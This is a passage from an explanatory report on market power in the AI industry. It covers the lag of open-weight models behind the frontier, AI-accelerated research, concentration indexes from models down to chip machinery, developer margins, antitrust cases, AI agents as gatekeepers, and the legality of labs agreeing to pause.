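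Other tests show longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the research group's measurements, puts open-weight models an average of three months behind the frontier in October 2025 and four months behind between January and May 2026, but about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

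Developers can also prepare for well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on those with public questions, but by eight to ten months on those with private ones. So the true gap for a customer with an unusual task is probably longer than three months.

Still, all these estimates are under a year, which supports Goldstein and Salib's claim that following is fast. They are weaker evidence that it is cheap, because they measure time, not money. The gap also hasn't closed completely. Dborin's blog post *Prediction* forecast that a frontier-level open model would appear on 3 December 2026, but on that day Raschka found the 93-day lag.

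The gap's effect on prices depends on what customers can do with the better model. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Kimi cost half as much as Claude Opus 5.5 and scored 55 on one widely used index, compared with 58 for Opus. Anthropic could presumably charge twice as much because some customers thought the better model was worth the higher price. If a model is the first that can do a $1 million engineering job, a three-month lead could be worth far more than the same lead in writing emails. According to Interconnects, the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible while open models catch up on the old ones.

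The leader also competes with other companies near the frontier, not only with open models. In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch AI's capabilities index, with Google close behind, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Anthropic moved ahead again in November. A company with two close rivals has much less power over prices than its lead over open models would suggest, unless the three avoid competing on price.

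### When AI speeds up AI research

Korinek and Vipra describe another route to monopoly, which they call the "intelligence feedback loop". A developer with better AI than its rivals can use that AI to build the next model sooner, which extends its lead and speeds up its research further. In the extreme case, an AI that improves itself without human help could put its developer far ahead of every competitor.

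Some evidence now supports the first step. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data in 2026. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

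The estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analysed the data. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. That could mean Anthropic accelerated more than its rivals, but METR also thought Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low or its models less tuned to benchmarks.

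Whether this creates a lasting lead depends on whether rivals speed up too. Suppose a follower starts three months behind the leader, and one or both companies then double their pace. The table shows progress in months at the old pace.

| Who speeds up | Gap in progress after a year | Lag in time after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3 months' worth | 3 months |
| Only the leader | 15 months' worth | 7.5 months |
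| Both | 3 months' worth | 1.5 months |

Epoch AI put the average lag at three months in October 2025, and Raschka put the best open model about three months behind just over a year later. The comparison is rough because the two indexes differ. But if Anthropic really did double its pace over that year, the leading open developers must also have sped up a good deal. A follower in the example would have to move about 75 per cent faster than before to stay three months behind. Followers can use AI for research too, including models that the leaders sell.

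Open models could also fall further behind in what they can do even if their lag in months stays the same. If the leading models start improving twice as fast, a three-month lag represents as much progress as a six-month lag did before.

All of this relies on public models. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If the leader uses a model internally for four months before releasing it, a follower that seems three months behind is really seven months behind. Withholding the model also stops rivals from distilling it or using it in their own research.

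A developer that keeps a model private gives up the revenue it could earn by selling access. That loss matters most to a company that needs revenue to pay for computing. But withholding the model could be worthwhile if it speeds up the company's research enough, or if the company can make money by using the model itself. Customers would then be able to buy older models at competitive prices but would have no access to the latest one.

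Anthropic already treats some of its knowledge of this acceleration as commercially valuable. It removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, explaining that the information "could accelerate other AI developers", as quoted in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). If that is true, what a leading developer learns from faster research is itself an advantage, at least until it leaks or a rival discovers the same thing.

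### What would prove either side wrong

Korinek and Vipra describe a tendency that other forces could offset, so a few more years of fierce competition wouldn't refute them if revenue kept growing as fast as costs. There would be good reason to doubt their argument if the cost of staying at the frontier kept multiplying and revenue grew more slowly, but the number of independent frontier developers didn't fall. A newcomer reaching the frontier without backing from a technology giant or a billionaire would also count against their argument.

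Goldstein and Salib's argument would fail if open-weight models fell years behind, or if developers stopped releasing them and no cheap closed models took their place. It would also fail if leading companies kept charging far more than cost for work that a rival's model did equally well. That would mean rivals can catch up without bringing prices down, perhaps because it is too difficult for customers to switch.

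Public benchmarks and prices can't reveal a lead that a company keeps to itself. To find one, an outside evaluator would have to compare unreleased models at several developers and check whether the gap between them was growing. METR's study is a start, but it had inside data from only one company.

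## How concentrated compute and models are

In August 2026, Akimitsu measured concentration across the whole AI supply chain using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). American agencies consider a market highly concentrated if its HHI is above 1,800. Models scored lowest, though they get most of the attention in debates about competition. The machines and factories behind AI chips scored far higher.

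### From models to machines

| Layer | Leading share | HHI | Equal firms that would give the same HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model usage | 19% (largest provider) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (largest firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| AI accelerators | about 86% (one firm) | at least 7,400 | 1.4 at most |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
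| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1 |

Accelerators are the chips that do AI calculations, and high-bandwidth memory is the fast memory stacked next to them. Advanced packaging joins the two into a working unit. Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines print the finest circuits.

The figures vary in quality. The figure for models comes from a single day, 20 July 2026, on the service OpenRouter. The figures for cloud computing, memory and packaging come from market-research firms and cover 2025. The 86 per cent for accelerators, a market that Nvidia dominates, is based on analysts' estimates. Akimitsu gives no index for accelerators, but a firm with that share alone would add 86², or about 7,400, to the index.

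Most of the scores are minimums, because Akimitsu squares only the shares of firms that the sources name. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) puts Amazon, Microsoft and Google at 29, 20 and 13 per cent of cloud spending in the third quarter of 2025, and the squares of those numbers add up to 1,410. Leaving out the rest of the market amounts to assuming that countless tiny firms share it. If six equal firms shared it instead, the index would be about 1,650.

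CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* reports that the three companies' combined share had reached 67 per cent by the second quarter of 2026. That share implies an index of about 1,500 or more. Google has been catching up with Amazon, gaining three percentage points over the year to the third quarter while Amazon lost three (Haranas, 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q3*).

But how the market is defined matters more than any of these changes. For 2023, the OECD brief cites a combined share of 74 per cent, while Synergy's figure was 61 per cent. The boundary between cloud customers and providers is also changing. Anthropic, a big cloud customer, entered Synergy's list of the ten largest cloud providers in 2026.

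A high concentration score upstream doesn't always threaten prices. Akimitsu points out that a more expensive input raises the cost of the finished product only in proportion to the input's share of that cost. China produces about 99 per cent of the world's gallium, a metal used in chips, which gives an index of 9,804. If gallium made up a thousandth of a chip's cost, doubling its price would add only 0.1 per cent. The danger is that China stops selling it, as it did to the United States in 2024. Server prices matter more because, by an estimate Akimitsu cites, servers account for 60 per cent of the cost of owning a large AI data centre. A 10 per cent markup on them would add 6 per cent to the total.

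### Gaps in the model figure

OpenRouter lets programmers send requests to many companies' models through one account. Its data leave out everything people type into ChatGPT and everything businesses buy directly from developers. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) decided against using OpenRouter to study open models because they thought its users and models were too narrow a selection and its figures were skewed towards models that are hard to buy elsewhere. Chinese developers accounted for about 66 per cent of its traffic in July 2026, which is very unlikely to be true of the whole market.

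OpenRouter also measures usage in tokens rather than revenue. If one provider sells 60 million tokens at $1 per million and another sells 40 million at $20 per million, the index is 5,200 by tokens but about 8,700 by revenue. In one week of August 2026, a cheap OpenAI model ranked third on OpenRouter, while Anthropic's more expensive Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment-research firm Sacra.

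Akimitsu's second measure counts the frontier models each organisation released. For 2025 it gives an index of around 490, equivalent to about 20 equal-sized firms. This is a poor guide to market power, since a model that nobody buys counts as much as the one behind ChatGPT. Grouping the same releases by country gives an index of about 4,000, because Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models and American ones 68. Concentration by country matters more to a government that fears losing access to foreign AI than to a customer choosing between two competing American companies.

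### Revenue and users

Revenue would be a better basis for the index, but few developers publish it. OpenAI took in $13.07 billion in 2025 and Anthropic $4.585 billion. If they had been the only sellers of AI models, their shares would have been 74 and 26 per cent and the index about 6,150. Google and many others also sold models, but they would have needed about $15 billion of combined revenue, spread over many small sellers, to bring the index below 1,800. So the market was probably much more concentrated by revenue than the OpenRouter figure suggests.

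The two companies' accounts are not quite comparable either. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that Anthropic records everything customers pay for its models through cloud partners as its own revenue, while OpenAI recorded only 20 per cent of such payments before 2026. The calculation above therefore understates OpenAI's lead.

That lead did not last, whereas a monopolist would be expected to keep its lead. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Anthropic's revenue was $16.956 billion, more than OpenAI's for all of 2025. An index for late 2026 would need matching figures from OpenAI, which PitchBook (2026) says filed for its own share sale in June, and from Google, whose AI revenue is spread across several businesses.

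Judging by user numbers, the consumer market has two large companies. Sacra reports that ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users in August 2026 and that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. The counts are not equivalent, because a weekly count would miss most people who open Gemini only once a month. Many people probably use both.

Anthropic, by contrast, got 74 per cent of its revenue from about 11,900 customers that each spent at least $100,000 over a year. If chatbots for the public and models for businesses are separate markets, a single concentration index for both can mislead. If two firms of equal size each had one of those markets to itself, the index would be 5,000 for the two markets combined but 10,000 for each one.

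### Who owns the computing power

Cloud revenue is also only a rough guide to AI computing, because it includes services such as file storage and website hosting. Epoch AI instead counts chips, converting each type into an equivalent number of H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, based on maximum calculating speed. By this measure, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

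Google had the most AI computing power, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates at around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total. An article on longform.social cites Epoch AI figures of just under 3.5 million for Microsoft, about 2.5 million for Amazon, 2.25 million for Meta and just over 1 million for Oracle. Those five companies' shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of roughly 1,200. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent of the world total, not counting smuggled chips or computing power rented abroad. Epoch AI's later estimate is about 10 per cent.

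Google's self-designed chips supply almost 4 million of its 5 million H100-equivalents, or about a fifth of the world's AI computing power, so Nvidia's share by computing power must be lower than 86 per cent. The 86 per cent figure may be higher because figures based on sales can leave out chips that a company makes for its own use.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their hardware, so ownership figures are a poor measure of the computing power they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using in December 2025, whoever owned it.

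| Developer | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Among these five alone, the central estimates give an index of about 2,200, compared with 2,000 if they were all the same size. So no developer was close to having a monopoly on the means of training a frontier model. Epoch AI also thinks the five together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power. In principle a well-funded newcomer could rent some of the rest, though the owners would have to agree, and several of them sell their own models.

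### Signs of rivalry among developers

The OECD measures competition between models more directly, by comparing language models' scores on common benchmarks with their prices per token. It places a model on the "AI Economic Frontier" if no rival offers the same quality for less. The number of developers with a model on that frontier rose from two to eight in three years, and they include both newcomers and established technology companies.

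Between January 2024 and April 2026, the number of developers selling language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 to 47, and the number of active models rose from 22 to 453. Over the same period, the OECD's quality-adjusted price index fell by nearly 80 per cent. The OECD also finds that companies frequently gain and lose places on the frontier, drawing partly on *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), by Demirer and colleagues.

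This is fairly strong evidence against a monopoly in models, and better evidence than the HHI from OpenRouter. But the index uses scores from benchmarks, which developers can prepare for. It also doesn't measure how many customers each of the eight developers has, and a developer can offer the best value on the market without attracting many.

The OECD warns that cheaper tokens don't guarantee cheaper AI. Agents, which carry out long jobs with little supervision, can use many times more tokens than chatbots. For example, if the price falls from $10 to $2 per million tokens, a chatbot's 1,000-token answer costs 0.2 cents instead of 1 cent. But a customer who starts using an agent that needs a million tokens for each job would pay $2 per job.

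The higher bill is not an overcharge if the agent does far more work, but it still matters to people who can't afford the agent. Higher token use also gives sellers a way to raise prices that a price-per-token index can miss. If a new model costs 20 per cent less per token but uses 50 per cent more tokens for the same job, the job costs 20 per cent more.

### Open models

Open-weight models hold prices down best if several organisations make them. Longpre and colleagues studied 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing such models, between June 2020 and August 2025. They counted each user at most once a day per model. For many comparisons they also excluded models more than a year old, because automatic software keeps downloading old models that nobody really uses.

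Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40 to 60 per cent of model downloads. Concentration fell sharply after the release of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that thousands of hobbyists adapted, and the share of downloads going to developers outside the top 20 grew from 20 per cent to more than half. Concentration began to rise again in 2025. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen had 14 per cent of downloads of models released in the year to August 2025, and China as a whole overtook the United States, by 17.1 per cent to 15.8.

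Even after that rise, the market was not very concentrated. The shares of the ten most-downloaded developers that year give an index of only about 460. But the largest of them, with 16.4 per cent, was lmstudio-community, a group that repackages other developers' models to run on ordinary computers. If all the models downloaded from it had been DeepSeek's, crediting those downloads to DeepSeek would raise the index to about 780.

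A high share of downloads would give a developer less power than the same share of sales. DeepSeek can't raise the price of a model that people have already downloaded, and any company with enough chips can sell access to that model. Open models also account for little of the industry's revenue. Longpre and colleagues cite research that found closed models accounted for 80 per cent of usage and 95 per cent of revenue.

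### From concentration to market power

There is one textbook model in which the HHI does measure market power. In Cournot competition, each firm selling the same product decides how much to supply, taking its rivals' output as given. The average Lerner index, weighted by market share, is then:

average Lerner index = (HHI / 10,000) / elasticity of demand

With four equal firms and an elasticity of 2, this gives 0.25 / 2, or 0.125, so an eighth of the price is markup. If the same four firms competed on price instead, and any of them could serve the whole market, the markup would fall to zero, but the HHI would still be 2,500.

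Concentration can also result from good performance. A developer that halves its running costs and cuts its price by 10 per cent will probably win customers from its rivals. The HHI and the developer's margin both rise, yet customers pay less. Akimitsu recounts that, for reasons like these, Steven Berry, Martin Gaynor and Fiona Scott Morton urged economists in 2019 to study each industry's costs and demand instead.

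### Margins along the supply chain

Company accounts show wide profit margins at chip and cloud companies and thin or negative ones at model developers. In the year to January 2025, Nvidia's operating profit was about 62 per cent of its revenue. In 2024, the share was about 37 per cent for Amazon's cloud business and about 14 per cent for Google's.

Nvidia's margin is the most suggestive of market power. Operating profit is calculated after subtracting research and design costs, so these fixed costs can't explain it the way training costs can explain a developer's high Lerner index. Nvidia does have powerful customers. Four or five of them supply about half its data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI, and Google has shown that a big buyer can design its own chips. Nvidia's 62 per cent margin suggests that the threat of customers doing this had not yet restrained prices very much.

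The cloud figures are harder to interpret. Amazon and Google sell similar services to similar customers, so a gap of more than 20 points probably reflects differences in their size and costs. Much of their cloud revenue came from ordinary computing, not AI.

OpenAI had an operating loss of $20.92 billion in 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors, which means it lost $1.60 for every dollar of revenue. If it earned a monopoly rent on its models, it spent all of that rent and more.

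Anthropic did better, though not as well as its first prospectus suggested. In an updated version in November 2026, it reported an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second, as Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, explains. The loss included $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations to charity. Leaving out those charges and pay in the form of shares, the margin was 15 per cent, down from 19 per cent. (The 11 per cent cited for that quarter before the update was too low.)

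About 80% of Anthropic's extra revenue went to computing suppliers. Its sales rose by $5.4 billion between the two quarters, while its spending on computing rose by about $4.3 billion, to $9.9 billion. Some of the added spending was for training future models.

Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts also reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, or more than 3 per cent. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, suggests that competitors' lower prices may have been the reason. A company that could ignore its rivals would have had less need to offer these cuts and discounts, although even a monopolist cuts prices when its costs fall.

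None of these figures is Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers. Before the public filing, PitchBook estimated that margin at about 44 per cent for the second quarter. The estimate now looks low compared with the 52 per cent of revenue left after all computing costs, including training. It could still be right if other direct costs were high, such as the cut that cloud companies take for selling Anthropic's models.

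High margins upstream might also come from a shortage of computing capacity, which would raise margins even if many firms shared the supply. About half of Anthropic's third-quarter computing bill, $5 billion, was for short-term contracts, which its prospectus says cost "significantly more" than comparable computing under long-term ones. *AWS vs Azure vs Google Cloud* (Sean, 2026) reports that all three big cloud companies were short of capacity that quarter. In a shortage, even a small provider can charge a premium for chips that are available immediately.

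The largest companies also don't seem to be holding back supply to keep prices up. According to figures cited in the OECD brief, the five biggest American technology firms invested $400 billion in 2025 and are forecast to invest $660 billion in 2026. High margins caused by scarcity should shrink as new data centres and chip factories open. If Nvidia and the cloud companies still earn high margins when computing power is plentiful, market power will be the better explanation.

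## What AI companies do to gain and keep market power

Even if Nvidia's high margins outlast the chip shortage, they will not be illegal in themselves. American law allows a company to have a monopoly and charge monopoly prices, but forbids it from getting or keeping that monopoly by improperly shutting out rivals. The outcome of a lawsuit therefore depends largely on what the company did.

### When a monopoly breaks the law

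Section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890 makes it illegal to monopolise a market. The Supreme Court set out the usual test in *United States v. Grinnell* (1966). A company violates Section 2 if it has monopoly power in a defined market and wilfully acquired or maintained that power, rather than growing through a better product, business skill or historical accident.

American courts rarely find monopoly power in a firm with less than half of its market. Nvidia's 86 per cent share of the AI accelerator market would probably be enough, but no developer dominates the market for models as clearly. A company without a monopoly can still be liable for attempting to get one if the plaintiff proves anticompetitive conduct, an intent to monopolise and a dangerous probability of success.

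Much of the market-power harm in the $30 task would therefore be legal. A firm can charge $15 for a task that costs it $3 if it is the only seller because nobody else has managed to build the AI. It could lose a monopolisation case if it had kept rivals out by threatening to boycott any cloud company that served them, although the buyer would pay the same $15.

European law goes a little further. Article 102, one of the EU's main competition rules, prohibits the abuse of a dominant position, and EU courts generally presume dominance at a market share of 50 per cent. Abuse includes charging unfairly high prices as well as excluding rivals, so the $15 could in principle be illegal by itself. But the European Commission rarely brings cases over price alone, partly because it would have to work out what a fair price was.

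### Cloud companies that invest in developers

Frontier developers need more computing power than their revenue has usually covered. Cloud companies have often supplied both the money and the computing power in return for shares. Fideres, an economic consultancy, reports that Amazon has agreed to invest up to $33 billion in Anthropic, alongside more than $100 billion of cloud capacity over a decade.

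Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied three such partnerships in a January 2025 report: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. Between them, the investors had obtained shares of revenue, rights to be consulted and some exclusivity. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud services. The staff worried that these terms could make it expensive to switch clouds, leave other developers short of computing power and engineers, and give the investors sensitive information about the technology. They did not conclude that any of the partnerships was illegal.

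Tech Policy Press' *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* treats the FTC report as a guide to bringing cases, because the deals tie promising developers to the companies they might otherwise displace. But the deals also have an innocent explanation, which is that a cloud company is better placed than a bank to finance a developer because it understands the business and can rent the computers to someone else if the developer fails. Anthropic also buys computing from Microsoft and SpaceX, so Amazon's investment in Anthropic has not locked out other suppliers.

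Stakes in several competitors are harder to defend. Fideres notes that Amazon is also investing $50 billion in OpenAI, and that Microsoft has a position in both developers. Suppose a cloud company owns a tenth of each of two developers. If one cuts its price and takes $100 million of profit from the other, the cloud company gains $10 million on one stake and loses $10 million on the other. It also loses a tenth of any profit the two developers together lose because of the price cut. The cloud company would therefore prefer that they didn't compete on price, though this matters only if it can influence their prices.

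### Chip suppliers that invest in their customers

In November 2025, Nvidia committed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic as part of a deal in which Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft, a large buyer of Nvidia's chips. Critics call such arrangements circular because some of the invested money comes back to the investor as sales.

When Nvidia invests in a developer that buys its chips, the investment can work as a hidden discount. At a 62 per cent operating margin, $10 billion of chips costs Nvidia about $3.8 billion to supply. If a developer spent a $10 billion investment entirely on those chips, Nvidia would have obtained $10 billion of shares for about $3.8 billion, without cutting its prices for other customers. To compete, a smaller chip designer would have to offer finance as well as a good chip.

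When chips are scarce, however, Nvidia could have sold the same chips to another customer for $10 billion, so it is betting on the developer rather than giving it a discount, and perhaps helping to decide who gets the chips. Suppliers in many industries also finance customers simply because they expect those customers to grow.

### Hiring the staff and licensing the technology

In March 2024, Microsoft hired the chief executive and most of the staff of Inflection, a chatbot developer, and paid to license its models. A deal like this can remove a competitor without the kind of purchase that the authorities would automatically review. But employees are free to change jobs, and a licence fee can return money to the investors in a start-up with few options left.

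Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that the hires and the licence together amounted to a merger, but cleared it because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much. Reviewing such deals as mergers seems right, because the same deal with a stronger rival could do real damage.

AEI's *In AI, Bigger Firms Mean Faster Progress* cites studies in which technology often became more widely used after large firms bought it, and in which start-ups innovated more because they hoped to be bought. These are real benefits, but a buyer can spread a technology widely and still charge more for it once the acquisition has removed a competitor.

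Blocking an acquisition can keep a company from controlling technology that its competitors rely on. Nvidia would have gained such control by buying Arm, whose designs many chipmakers license, but it abandoned the purchase after the FTC sued to stop it. The Financial Times opinion article *AI poses a new antitrust problem* credits Arm's independence with allowing Google to compete with Nvidia in AI chips. This overstates the case, since Google was designing AI chips years before Nvidia's bid.

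### Defaults and bundles

A company that already has a billion users can promote its own assistant to them. If Microsoft includes an assistant in an office subscription and a rival charges $15 a month, the rival's product has to be worth at least $15 a month more to customers. Fideres adds that Microsoft's Copilot works throughout Windows, Teams and Office, while competing assistants can mostly only read what is in those programs, not act on it.

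Companies have good reasons to build an assistant into their existing products. The assistant is more useful if it can see the user's calendar, and limiting outsiders' access protects private messages. To tell whether a company is acting for these reasons or to exclude rivals, one can ask whether a rival that met the same security standards would get the same access.

Meta's treatment of WhatsApp is the clearest test so far. The company changed its policy on other AI providers' access to the messaging service while promoting its own assistant there. Italy's competition authority imposed interim measures (orders that apply during an investigation), and the European Commission opened its own case. How quickly regulators act matters because people who get used to one assistant may not try another when the case ends.

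### Who gets the best models

Developers sell their models to application companies and also compete with those companies. A developer could give its own applications the newest model first, and could charge competitors more or cut them off. In June 2025, Anthropic gave Windsurf, a maker of coding tools, a few days' notice before ending most of its direct access to Claude models. Windsurf's tools competed with Anthropic's coding product, and the press had reported that OpenAI was about to buy the company.

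Anthropic said that it was short of computing power and that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Both reasons are believable, and American law generally leaves companies free to choose their customers. A developer may also restrict a powerful model to vetted customers because the model could help hackers, but this still gives those customers a head start on their competitors.

Brookings' *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* argues that new companies can't compete if their suppliers can "pull the plug at will". *AI Neutrality* (2026) recommends a neutrality requirement modelled on the rules once proposed for broadband providers. This requirement would help protect companies from cut-offs like Windsurf's, but not from high prices. A developer could charge every application company $15, including its own application division, and still be neutral. But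 the division's payment would stay within the developer, so only the outside companies would really be paying.

### Where enforcement stood in 2026

| Authority | Practice or deal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| US FTC | Nvidia's bid for Arm | Lawsuit in 2021; Nvidia withdrew in 2022 |
| US FTC | Cloud partnerships with developers | Staff study in 2025; no finding of illegality |
| US FTC | Microsoft's AI and cloud practices | Reported scrutiny |
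| US federal court | Google's payments for default search placement | Ruled illegal in 2024; ban on exclusive deals, including for Gemini, in 2025 |
| UK CMA | Microsoft–OpenAI, Amazon–Anthropic and Google–Anthropic | Outside its merger powers (2024–25) |
| UK CMA | Microsoft–Inflection | Treated as a merger but cleared (2024) |
| UK CMA | Google's search services | Conduct requirements (June 2026) |
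| Italy's AGCM | Meta AI on WhatsApp | Interim measures (December 2025) |
| European Commission | Meta's WhatsApp policy; Google's AI Overviews | Investigations opened in 2025 |

The orders in the table all concern companies that were already powerful in search or messaging. None breaks up a partnership between a cloud company and a developer. In the Google case, the court tried to protect a new market by stopping Google from making Gemini exclusive on other companies' devices, but Google can still pay for prominent placement.

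Europe also has the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which bans large platforms from favouring their own services. According to Brookings, the European Commission recently decided not to extend it to generative AI services. ICLE's *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries* argues that the Act was designed around established technology platforms and could soon be out of date.

Fideres thinks existing law is adequate but slow. Most of the feared harm hasn't happened yet, so American plaintiffs would have to rely on claims of attempted monopolisation, and private lawyers have little past damage to claim for. Fideres therefore wants public authorities, including state attorneys general, to act while customers can still switch. They risk intervening in a market whose leader would have changed anyway, as it did when OpenAI lost its early lead.

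### AI agents as gatekeepers

An AI agent that shops, makes bookings and reads the news for someone determines which sellers and sources that person sees. The Open Markets Institute's *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway* (2026) warns that such agents could concentrate market and political power in a few companies. *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026) sets out the report's economic concerns. A dominant agent could charge merchants high commissions, favour those that paid for placement, or use data about each customer to help set the highest price that customer would accept.

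Colville accepts that these risks are smaller if people can easily change agents. He doubts they will be able to, because Google, Meta and Microsoft already own many of the products an agent needs. He counts 29 Google products connected to its Gemini assistant, including Gmail, Maps and Android.

Fideres also warns of contracts that stop merchants from selling more cheaply elsewhere. Suppose a shop needs $50 for a kettle after commission, and an agent that takes 10 per cent handles half its sales. Without such a contract, the shop would charge $50 on its own website and about $55.56 through the agent. If the contract requires one price everywhere, the shop has to charge about $52.63, so people who never use the agent help to pay its commission. A competing agent that took only 2 per cent couldn't offer a cheaper kettle, so it would struggle to attract users.

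Agents could also weaken the companies that now control access to customers. KGI's *Agentic Information Future* suggests that agents could seriously disrupt search and social media, or replace them. An agent can compare fifty shops, while a person may look at only the first three results. Amazon has tried to block a shopping agent made by the start-up Perplexity from buying on its site, which suggests that it takes the threat seriously. How much competition agents bring will depend partly on whether Amazon is allowed to block them.

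*Protocols and Power* (Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) proposes giving authorised AI applications a guaranteed right to read a user's data and take actions on services such as Gmail and Slack, with the user's permission. People could then switch agents without switching email services. But more companies would handle private data, and a hijacked agent could do more damage.

### What a bust could do

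A collapse in AI investment might not end the large companies' market power. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a bust like those of the railway age could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

Anthropic's contracts would require it to pay for most of the computing it has ordered even if its revenue stalled, while Amazon and Google could draw on profits from their other businesses. American merger law also allows a company to buy a failing competitor that would otherwise close, provided no buyer less harmful to competition is available. In a general bust, such a buyer might not exist.

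But a bust would also leave many cheap computers, which would help newcomers and reduce scarcity rent even as market power grew. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* also describes post-bust consolidation as a real possibility, but suggests that open-weight models might support later innovation. These models would still be usable if their developers went bankrupt. Newcomers' access to the computers would depend on who bought the data centres, so regulators might do more good by watching those sales than by trying to rescue every developer.

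A bust would also hurt people outside the AI industry. The Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy’s Financing Web* (2026) stresses that people who own no AI shares would bear some of the risk. West (2026) told the US Senate's banking committee that AI companies increasingly finance data centres through complex and opaque arrangements, which makes it hard to know who would take the losses. Those losses would be a third kind of economic harm, since a bust could cost people their savings even if AI replaced no workers and every seller charged a competitive price.

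### When rivals agree to slow down

Competition law is hardest to apply when leading developers want to slow down together for safety. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. He conceded that some of this coordination was "legally challenging" and would need government support.

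On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation to pace frontier development and set a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that developers would have to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, the chief scientist had already suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the common metric.

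Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers agreements between companies. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts judge most agreements by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. Courts condemn a few kinds without hearing any justification, including agreements between competitors to limit output. A joint pause by AI labs looks a lot like such an agreement.

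The legal risk of a pause depends on how it is arranged. If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little risk. If each signs a separate contract with the same outside auditor, who tests the models and triggers the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend but still resembles a joint restraint. A formal pact among developers is the riskiest option. The firm commitments, inspections and penalties that would make a pause work would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

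Safety may not be an accepted defence in antitrust cases. In 1978, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the US Supreme Court by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court rejected the argument because Congress had already chosen competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI developers because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on outsiders, but few company lawyers would want to rely on that.

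Anthropic's own six-week delay therefore raises little legal concern, and obeying a law that required such a delay would not be a conspiracy. A private agreement to stay below a perplexity limit would carry much more legal risk.

AI users in Florida and California have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google over the September proposal, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. The users say a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. Vanderpool (2026) reports that the complaint relies heavily on public replies the other companies' leaders gave on the day Amodei's essay appeared. Public support for an idea is weak evidence of an agreement, though private messages could provide stronger evidence.

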